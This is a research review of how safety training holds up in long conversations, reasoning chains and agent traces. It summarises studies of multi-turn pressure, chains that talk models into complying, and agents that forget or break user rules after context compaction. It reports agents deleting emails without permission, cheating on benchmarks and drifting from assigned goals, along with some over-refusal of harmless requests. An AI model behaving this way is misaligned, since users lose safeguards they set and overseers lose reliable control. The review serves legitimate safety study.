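| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall happens early. On the medical request, Llama lost about 11 percentage points per reply up to the sixth, and about half a point per reply after that.

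Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. As evidence, they point out that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over the conversation, by Llama Guard's labels, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Harsher requests therefore don't seem to explain the decline. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a message as mild as "please continue," and they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

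Their explanation could account for a large drop in safe replies. Suppose a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one 15% of the time, and an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one only 5% of the time. Starting from a safe first reply, the safe share would fall to 50% at the sixth reply and settle at 25%. This is close to the results for GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, even though neither probability changes with length. In this example, the safe share falls because the model is more likely to switch from safe to unsafe than to switch back, while its training remains as strong at the fiftieth reply as at the second.

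Fixed chances can't explain everything, since safety in the study declined further near the end of the long conversations. Researchers could use the existing transcripts to measure how often a safe reply follows an unsafe one, and whether that changes as the conversation goes on. They could then test the cause by replacing the earlier unsafe replies with refusals of the same length and checking whether later replies become safer. If so, the unsafe replies would be the cause; otherwise, length or the user's persistence would be a better explanation.

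These results also seem to conflict with the header experiments. In Any-Depth Alignment, a new header after harmful text brought back most refusals in well-aligned models. Here, every reply begins with a new header, yet about half the replies are unsafe by the sixth, so returning a model to the start of an answer doesn't reliably make it refuse. One likely reason for the difference is that the user asks again before each reply, whereas an inserted header follows the harmful text directly. The medical request is also less blatant than most of AdvBench, and a safety classifier and a keyword search measure different things.

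The study tests only two requests and uses one automated judge, and the surrounding conversation may have affected that judge's labels. The results show what sustained pressure can do to these models but don't estimate how often long conversations go wrong.

### Recent Claude models

Since Claude Opus 4.6, outside users of Anthropic's new models generally can't run the basic test, because they can no longer supply an unfinished reply for the model to complete. Anthropic's automated audit includes a weaker version, in which an investigator model inserts complete harmful replies into the conversation as if the tested model had written them.

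Newer models don't always do better on such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model as somewhat more vulnerable to supplied text than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely to continue misaligned actions that it had supposedly begun on its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also observed this, though Anthropic does not consider the behaviour entirely new or actively dangerous. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better resistance to misuse than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse results with supplied text. Resisting a harmful request and stopping a harmful answer already under way therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. Mythos 5.1 later scored better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 on the audit's measure, but slightly worse than Opus 5.

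In ordinary multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. It also stopped helping partway through one influence-operations test, where it helped with legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

On child safety, 99.9% of the model's responses to single harmful requests were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of multi-turn conversations. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. A model with a constant 98.3% chance of replying well would get through ten replies without a failure 84% of the time. The multi-turn figure rose to 100% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions, so the underlying model could behave appropriately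 throughout a conversation when the context supported it.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, a similarly large effect of configuration. Evidence on current models is more limited for very long interactions. Anthropic notes that it may take many turns to talk a model into misaligned actions, and that its audit covers such long exchanges less well.

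## Whether refusals survive a long reasoning chain

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or helping with its first token, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that whether a reasoning model refuses could be determined before the chain begins, during it, or at the step from the chain to the answer.

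The chain is also trained differently. RL with verifiable rewards scores only the result, so the chain's wording affects the reward only if it changes the result. Many smaller reasoning models instead learn by imitating a larger model's chains. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which several of these studies use, by fine-tuning a Llama model on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had also had safety training, but DeepSeek documents none for the distilled model.

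The harm horizon may also come much later in a reasoning chain. If a judge scores only the final answer, thousands of tokens can pass before anything that counts as harmful appears. Training could then change the chance of a refusal at any sentence that affects the answer, unless the opening already determines the answer.

### A sharp drop at the end of the chain

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe to track refusal along the reasoning chain. Each training example contained a prompt, a reasoning chain and the fixed tokens that close the chain. The refusal examples used harmful AdvBench requests that the model had turned down, and the rest used harmless requests with helpful answers. The probe's only input was the last layer's hidden state at the final token before the answer. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

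They then used the probe to compute a probability, the refusal score, at every token of the chain. In poorly aligned models, the score climbed gradually, levelled off, and fell abruptly over the last few tokens. The plateau was about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better aligned, the score fell little or not at all at the end, and sometimes rose.

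In this "refusal cliff", the score stays high until the tokens that close the chain, however long the chain is, and then drops. If training wore off as the chain grew, the score would instead fall gradually, and longer chains would end lower.

The meaning of the plateau is less certain. All the refusals in the probe's training data followed harmful requests, and all the helpful answers followed harmless ones, so the probe may partly detect harmful subject matter. The researchers also trained it only at the closing tokens, then applied it to much earlier tokens. A high score in the middle of a chain might therefore reflect harmful subject matter even if the model was never going to refuse.

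In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured how well hidden states separate chains that end in refusal from chains that end in compliance. In all four of their main models, the separation was high at the first token of the chain, lower through the middle, and high again at the end. This is consistent with a refusal score that stays high mid-chain whether the model ends up refusing or complying. Part of the dip may come from the measure itself, because it divides by the variation between chains, which use much the same tokens at the start and end but differ more in the middle.

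Yin and colleagues did find that when they cut the chain short and forced the model to answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. But a shorter chain also contains less planning of the answer and fewer arguments for giving it, so the result doesn't show that length itself was the cause.

The closing tokens are nearly identical in every chain, so whatever lowers the score there must come from earlier text through attention. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Two DeepSeek distilled models had started at over 30% on one of the two test sets.

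The result is odd given that Any-Depth Alignment brought refusals back by inserting an assistant header after harmful text. The end of a reasoning chain also marks the start of a visible answer, but in these models it has the opposite effect. This may be because distilled models learned from chains in which a helpful answer nearly always followed the closing tokens.

### Which sentence settles the outcome

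Yamaguchi's group looked for the decision to refuse or comply in the text of the reasoning chain instead of the hidden states. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, and sampled five chains per request and five answers per chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed more closely than answers from different chains. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation among answers from one chain was 0.003, so the score was almost fixed once the chain was written.

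To find where in the chain this happens, the group cut chains after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the chain and an answer ten times from each cut. If five of the ten attempts end in refusal when the chain is cut after the third sentence, and all ten do when it is cut after the fourth, then the fourth sentence settled the outcome.

The researchers ran this test only on requests where the score clearly depended on the chain. The standard deviation of the scores had to be at least 0.43 across all answers to a request, but average at most 0.03 among answers from the same chain. If every score were 0 or 1 and each chain always gave the same result, only requests where two or three of the five chains ended in refusal would qualify. The researchers drew 32 such requests for each model. Because this selection largely guarantees that the spread starts high and ends near zero, the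 informative result is how quickly it falls in between.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B it fell early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the chain.

For one request about identity theft, the group fixed the distilled Llama model's opening sentence and sampled 15 completions. The average score was 0.98 when the opening treated the crime as a puzzle to work out and 0.00 when it noted that somebody was asking about it. The same sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. Puzzle-like openings did not always produce high scores, however, as another one scored only 0.18 in the Llama model.

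On these requests, the distilled model's alignment seems to be as shallow as an ordinary chat model's, but concentrated in the first sentence of the chain instead of the first words of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B does not follow this pattern. OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety policies in its chain and then rewarded safe results, so more of the chain may affect the outcome. But it is also the larger model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. The estimates are also rough, because with only ten completions per cut, a true refusal rate of 50% would be measured with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

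Ri and colleagues studied a broader set of requests, 2,500 harmful and several thousand harmless, in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe of the hidden state at the first token of the chain predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The text of that token was almost useless for predicting refusal.

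The two studies are compatible because the probe can identify requests that a model usually refuses, while the chain determines the outcome in close cases. The hidden state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If five chains for one request all begin with "Okay", the probe therefore gives the same prediction for all five, even if two end in refusal and three in compliance.

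Ri's group also concludes that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the chain. They cut each chain at that point, forced the model to answer eight times, and found that the answers mostly agreed. But this agreement shows only that the first fifth leads to a consistent answer, and the full chain could consistently lead to a different one. Yamaguchi's group used a better test, letting the model finish its reasoning from each cut.

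A separate test on the same models checked whether their reasoning switched between refusal and compliance. Three frontier models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched sides at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. Most switches came when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. When a switch did change the refusal rate, the change was nearly always towards the new stance, so these models do sometimes change course in the chain.

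### Chains that argue for complying

Models can also turn from refusal to compliance. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that developers had further trained on mathematics, science or code. The models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before that training and 60% to 95% afterwards, with no trick in the prompt.

Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain that contained arguments for complying. More than 85% of these chains also contained a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. One chain about stealing card details included speculation that the user might be a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested it. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, 95% to 99% of the answers were correct.

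To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach stopped the chain at an excuse and resampled until the model wrote something else. The excuses raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 points on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. Increasing the signal of perceived harm after an excuse brought back refusals.

Refusal does weaken partway through these chains, but their length is a poor explanation. The researchers limited them to 500 tokens. In s1.1-7B, the model they studied most closely, the compliance measure was already far higher than before reasoning training at the last token of the prompt, before the chain began. The extra training had shifted the model towards helping, and the chain supplied excuses for doing so. These excuses do not always decide the answer. After the researchers added safety examples to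 the training data, about 37% of the model's safe responses still followed a chain that contained an excuse.

### A claim that depth itself does damage

Wu, Xiong and colleagues make the strongest claim about length. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (September 2026), they argue that models become less aligned as they reason more deeply, which they call alignment collapse. They varied depth by limiting the chain to 0 (reasoning off), 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Most of these tests used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with some on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6.

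Their main measure of alignment is not about refusals. It is the share of a model's accuracy on mathematics or logic problems that disappears when the researchers add distracting text:

loss rate = (accuracy on clean problems − accuracy with distraction) / accuracy on clean problems.

One kind of distraction is an irrelevant sentence. The other is a story in which a child asks a grandparent for help with the problem. With the story, Qwen3-14B gave these results on the 2024 AIME:

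| Token limit | Clean problems | With the story | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reasoning off) | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

The loss rate more than triples, but reasoning improves accuracy both with the story and without it, and much more without it. This is better described as distraction than as a loss of alignment. In one case, more reasoning did reduce accuracy. On logic problems with an irrelevant sentence, Qwen3-14B fell from 79.6% at the 2,048-token limit to 73.3% at 4,096.

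A token limit also sets only the maximum length of a chain. A model may finish an easy problem in 600 tokens under either limit but run out of tokens on a hard one. If the story makes chains longer, more of them will hit the limit before reaching an answer, which would lower accuracy even if the model follows the problem just as well.

For refusals, Wu and colleagues used the 520 requests in AdvBench, either plain or in one of three hostile forms. Two of the forms disguise the wording of the request and one tries to persuade the model. These are the refusal rates with reasoning off and then with a 4,096-token limit:

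| Request | DeepSeek | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% → 99.6% | 100% → 99.8% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Disguised, method A | 3.3% → 2.2% | 92.3% → 57.4% | 95.2% → 70.6% |
| Disguised, method B | 36.0% → 28.5% | 46.4% → 40.0% | 58.1% → 39.6% |
| Persuasive | 87.5% → 87.7% | 85.6% → 73.1% | 90.4% → 84.0% |

Turning on reasoning reduces refusals of plain requests by less than half a percentage point. Large drops occur only when the input is also hostile. Some of those drops may occur because reasoning helps the model decode disguised requests that it otherwise couldn't understand well enough to answer. The drops are smaller for persuasive requests, which don't need decoding.

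The table compares only two modes, with no intermediate depth. Switching modes changes the output format and the behaviour trained with it, as well as the number of tokens. The DeepSeek column also changes the model, from V3 to R1. In a further experiment, the researchers added instructions that made models reason at length. They report larger drops at greater depth under hostile input, while refusals of plain requests stayed above 98%. The added instructions also change the input, so this experiment doesn't isolate length either.

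Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to attention dilution. A model's attention weights add up to 1 at each step, so the original request must get less if the growing chain of reasoning gets more. If every token had the same raw score, a 100-token request would have all the weight before the chain starts and 2.4% after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. But if each token of the request scored 3.7 higher than each token of the chain, the request would still get half the weight, because e to the power 3.7 is about 40. A model can learn to keep attending to important earlier tokens, though the group's measurements show attention to the input falling as chains grow.

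Their remedy, which places a second copy of the request after the chain, right next to the answer, gives a rough test of this explanation. If distance from the request were the main problem, the second copy should have restored most refusals. For Qwen3-8B, it recovered about a fifth of the drop in refusals with method A, almost none with persuasion, and slightly more than the whole drop with method B. Dilution may contribute, but something else causes most of the two larger drops, those with method A and persuasion.

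Ri's group came closer to varying only the length of the reasoning. They cut chains to a fraction of their natural length before forcing an answer, and extended others by blocking the token that ends the reasoning. Up to the natural end, more reasoning tended to make most models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, whereas GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Reasoning past the natural end changed little, although compliance would have kept rising there if refusals eroded steadily with length.

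In ordinary use, any correlation between long reasoning chains and harmful answers is likely to be misleading. A chain that ends in refusal can be very short, as in one example where GPT-OSS-20B takes a few sentences to identify a drug request as disallowed. A chain that plans a detailed answer is longer. Longer chains would therefore end in harmful answers more often even if length had no effect on refusal.

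### Reasoning as a chance to notice harm

Reasoning should arguably help a model refuse, because a model that starts to comply in its chain hasn't yet told the user anything and can reconsider with each new sentence. Models correct mistakes in math this way, with sentences that begin with "Wait".

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that a reasoning chain can also preserve a refusal. They altered the internal activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to push it towards complying. The alteration reversed only 39% of refusals when the original chain was left in place, compared with 70% when the chain was removed. When the altered model wrote a new chain, 94% reversed. About half of that effect remained when the researchers kept the new chain but stopped altering the activations. A chain therefore tends to keep the model refusing or complying, whichever the chain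 supports, much as the opening of an ordinary answer does.

Comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off have produced mixed results. In Cisco's tests, reasoning roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Ri and colleagues found that it left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and that no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that reasoning changed the rate of open non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models. In *UtilityBench* (2026), models with reasoning on declined less often when they should have, though that benchmark is more about the consequences of wrong answers than about harmful requests.

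Current Claude models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, which leaves little room for reasoning to help or hurt. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review of Anthropic's published tests, reports harmless responses to 99.78% of such requests. Extended thinking had a visible effect only on harmless requests, where it raised the refusal rate. That rate was 0.23% overall. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. So a capable reasoning model can keep refusing harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, at least when the harmful request is direct. In smaller open models, safety training has often raised over-refusal.

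All these tests present the harmful request before the chain begins, so the model can decide whether to refuse in its first sentence. A harder test would use a problem that looks harmless until several thousand tokens into the reasoning, so that nothing in the opening leads toward a refusal. Researchers could build matched pairs of such problems, with the danger apparent early in one and late in the other, and compare how often the model stops.

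## Whether trained behaviour holds through long agent traces

Agents face that harder test in ordinary work. A request to tidy an inbox or repair a program looks harmless, and the step that could do damage may come hours later. The software around the model, called a harness, runs a loop. The model writes a message that calls a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next message. The agent trace is the full record of these messages and results.

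Much of a trace is text the model did not write, such as files, web pages and error logs. The model also begins a new message after every tool result, so a single task can contain hundreds of assistant headers. When the trace nears the context limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. After this step, which developers call compaction, the original instructions may no longer be in the context.

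A long task need not require a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can read at once, and what the system retains from one step to the next. With frequent summaries, a harness can run a thousand-step task in a short context.

Restarting with each message should help trained behaviour last, because every message begins at token position zero, where tuned and base models differ most. In Any-Depth Alignment, an extra header was enough to bring back most refusals. The restarts alone would keep an agent's later messages as safe as its first, but the text before each message keeps growing, and the instructions at the top make up a shrinking share of it. The agent's earlier messages also set a pattern, which may be why fresh headers did not keep the replies safe in Salmani and Lewis's conversations.

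### Refusals in a padded context

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested how context length affects an agent. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several tool calls, along with harmless counterparts, and padded the context with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference text on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks, placed either before or after the task. They chose the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps and names the first tool, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty.

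With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the final rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, while the rate halved according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high and steady up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths and then more as it neared its limit.

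Length can evidently change how often a model refuses, but the direction depends on the model. If tuning wore off with length, all four models should have moved towards their base models and refused less, but only Grok 4 Fast clearly did. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate didn't move in one direction, since it was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

The models also became worse at the tasks themselves. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score on them dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, although its advertised context window is 2 million. Grok refused least at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmful tasks had collapsed by then too. A model that has lost track of the request may fail to refuse because it can't tell what was asked. It may also refuse because it can't find a coherent request, and the researchers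 suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

Padding did less damage before the task than after it, for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4.1-nano also handled coherent prose better than random tokens, and handled descriptions of other tasks worst. A real agent trace doesn't contain random tokens or a single block of filler, and it includes the agent's own earlier work, so these results are better evidence about long inputs than about long agent tasks.

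A small share of refusals came only after the agent had called a tool, and for Grok 4 Fast that share grew with length. By then, the agent may have run a search or sent a request to an outside service. Stopping partway is a kind of recovery, but a refusal rate alone doesn't show what the agent did before refusing.

### Rules from many turns earlier

Many of the rules an agent must follow come from its user rather than its training. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents still follow such a rule after the conversation has moved on, with nobody trying to trick them. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The next 84 messages are about the literature of Kyoto, the Japanese writing system and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file.

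The group built 103 scenarios of this type, covering email, finance, files and other areas. Each came in four versions, with a short or a long history and with the rule either repeated in the final request or left out. They ran every version five times per model. These are the shares of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
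|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

The group's main figure for GPT-5.5 is slightly lower, at 11.5%, because it includes only the pairs of runs in which the model followed the rule when the user repeated it and broke it when the user didn't.

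GPT-5.5 follows the rule less reliably only when the history is long and the user's latest request leaves the rule out. With the same wording after a short history, it finished the task and broke the rule in only 1.0% of runs, so it normally treats the rule as still in force when the user says "delete the file" without repeating the request for a backup. A long digression might make it more reasonable to think the user has dropped that request, though the user does ask the agent to resume the earlier task.

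The long histories are only about 6,000 tokens, a tiny part of these models' context windows. The change of subject may matter more than the distance. The study doesn't vary the two separately, and a version with 6,000 tokens of work on the same files would help separate their effects.

The group's defence, STAR-Guard, stores rules outside the conversation. When a user states a rule, a language model records where it applies, what triggers it and what it requires. When a later request matches a stored rule, the software adds the rule to it. Ordinary code then checks each tool call before it runs, and either carries out a missing step, such as the backup, or blocks the call. With GPT-5.5, violations fell from 12.4% to zero, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

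For Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules without the code check cut violations from 31.1% to 4.3%. The code check alone cut them to 2.1%, and the two together cut them to 1.9%. A prompt reminder, which left the model to find the rule itself, cut them only to 28.0%. The benchmark suits this defence because all its rules require one specific action before another, and code can verify that order. A rule such as "don't send anything that would embarrass the client" would be much harder to check.

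### Rules that summaries leave out

In Shen's scenarios the rule is still in the context, but compaction can remove it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

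The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule by making deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

Newer models lose rules this way too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on a benchmark that requires rebuilding a program from its behaviour. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so an omitted rule seldom returns.

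On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.7 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.5. This difference between models may account for part of the rise between the first summary and the tenth. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries in the average.

The same group examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "Don't touch the payments code" may be recorded only in the conversation.

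### Trained norms and written rules

An agent that deletes a file without a backup could have forgotten an instruction, or the effect of its training to behave carefully could have weakened. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separates these explanations better than the other studies do, by comparing rules that exist only in the context with norms that models learned in training.

Five of the nine tasks involved company rules that a model could not infer from its training, such as never emailing anyone outside the firm or never spending more than $100 without approval. The other four involved actions that tuned models often refuse even without a rule, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or turning off audit logs. In each task, the agent first received the rule, then worked through harmless requests until the harness compacted the history, and then received a request that would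 break the rule.

None of the seven models broke any rule when they had the full history. After compaction, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the trained norms. Violations of the disclosure and audit-log norms did not rise. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary, so the agent was still willing to obey it.

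The trained norms presumably held because behaviour trained into the weights doesn't depend on what a summary includes. The test is small, with three runs per task and model, and covers only a few thousand tokens. It shows that trained norms can survive the loss of the written rule, but it doesn't test whether they would survive 200,000 tokens of work.

"Forgotten" also covers two different failures. After compaction the rule may be gone from the context, in which case no training could make the model follow it. In Shen's long conversations the rule is still there and the model doesn't apply it. Following an instruction from eighty messages ago is a trained habit, since pretraining doesn't particularly encourage it. If developers teach that habit mostly on short conversations, it may not extend to long ones. That would be a weakness of tuning at length, but a narrower one than a general return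 to the base model, because repeating the rule restored nearly all the lost compliance.

Forgetting doesn't explain all of these failures. When the researchers repeated the rule after compaction in the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least some sessions, the summary had recast the job as deleting unwanted mail, so the agent was working from both the repeated rule and a task description that favoured deletion. Salle and colleagues also found that cheating on the coding benchmark began before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in the context.

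### Drift away from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's movement away from the objective in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent had to pursue either profit or low carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted heavily when it had to pursue one goal for a while and then return to another.

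To test whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift, the group replaced the first phase of work with a single token repeated to the same total length. Drift mostly fell well below its original level. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, drift rose as these replies accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier turns, although most of the correlations supporting this interpretation were not statistically significant.

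Newer models resist the pressure better but can still pick up drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the same models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway, only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal consistently. Some of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell what the previous agent had bought.

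This is another form of failed recovery. The models continue a course already under way, as chat models do after a harmful opening, and a new assistant header before each step doesn't always prevent it.

Agents can also drift towards their training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row under a system prompt that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. In one setting, the prompt told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, and the code had comments supporting the check. GPT-5 mini followed the prompt at first, but by step 9 it was disobeying the prompt in all ten runs. When the prompt required the check and the comments favoured speed, the model hardly drifted.

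GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise drifted towards protecting personal data but not away from it. If the effect of tuning were weakening, we would expect caution about security and privacy to fade first. Instead, these models followed their trained preference over the written instruction. The comments did give new reasons for the change, including legal penalties, so an agent could defend it as good judgement. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, drifting away from privacy under pressure. The researchers suggest that its safety training may be weaker.

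### Small errors over many steps

Long runs would fail more often than short ones even if the model didn't change during the run. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 99% per step, an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and 5% of three-hundred-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90% of hundred-step tasks.

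*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared this formula with 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. The formula described the decline better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the task most like real agent work, the model follows a hidden chain of links, and each tool call reveals the next link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen.

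A constant error rate explains only part of that fall. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links, so a constant error rate would predict 76% with sixteen, but the actual figure was 13%. Mittal argues that errors become more likely as a run goes on, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a fresh error stayed the same, because once an account balance is wrong, every later balance is wrong too. The right measure is the error rate among runs with no mistakes so far.

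The paper's forecasts for real benchmarks also call for caution. They combine a mean reliability of 0.61 per step with a 42% success rate over eight steps, but an agent with a reliability of 0.61 at every step would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power). The figures could be averages over tasks of very different difficulty. All the models are old and far weaker than current agents.

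The study is more useful on whether the number of steps or the number of tokens causes the failures. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36%. They fell at much the same rate when the model received all the operations in one prompt. When Mittal shortened the context by trimming old turns, the odds fell faster, halving with each doubling, apparently because the agent lost its own earlier working.

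The same arithmetic applies to misconduct. Shen and colleagues show that if an agent has at least a chance ε of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.5% and 200 opportunities, that is 63%. Most runs of that length would then include a violation, even if the agent were no more likely to break the rule at the last opportunity than at the first. To show that training weakens during a run, researchers would have to show that the chance of a violation at each opportunity rises.

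### Shorter messages after hours of work

One measured change that builds up over hours is that agents' messages get shorter. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on 75 machine-learning competitions. Average message length fell by 30% to 45%, depending on the agent, between the first two hours and hours three to five.

The researchers interpret this as the agents reasoning less hard. It could also be because the work changes, since an agent designs a solution early on and may later have only small adjustments left. Their second experiment is some evidence against this explanation. Two different agents took turns on the same files, each starting with an empty context after the other had run at most five experiments. Average message length in the later phase was 86% of its early level, compared with 61% for agents working alone.

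An agent working alone also begins each message after a new header, so the header by itself doesn't restore the early behaviour. Clearing the context may restore it, but the experiment changed both the model and the context at each handover, and a second agent might find more to do. Having one agent hand over to a fresh copy of itself would isolate the effect of the reset.

### Misconduct and false reports

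Laboratories have begun to see problems that appear only in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff observed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole traces before restoring limited access. OpenAI's explanation is that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is the compounding argument again, and it doesn't require the effect of training to weaken during a run.

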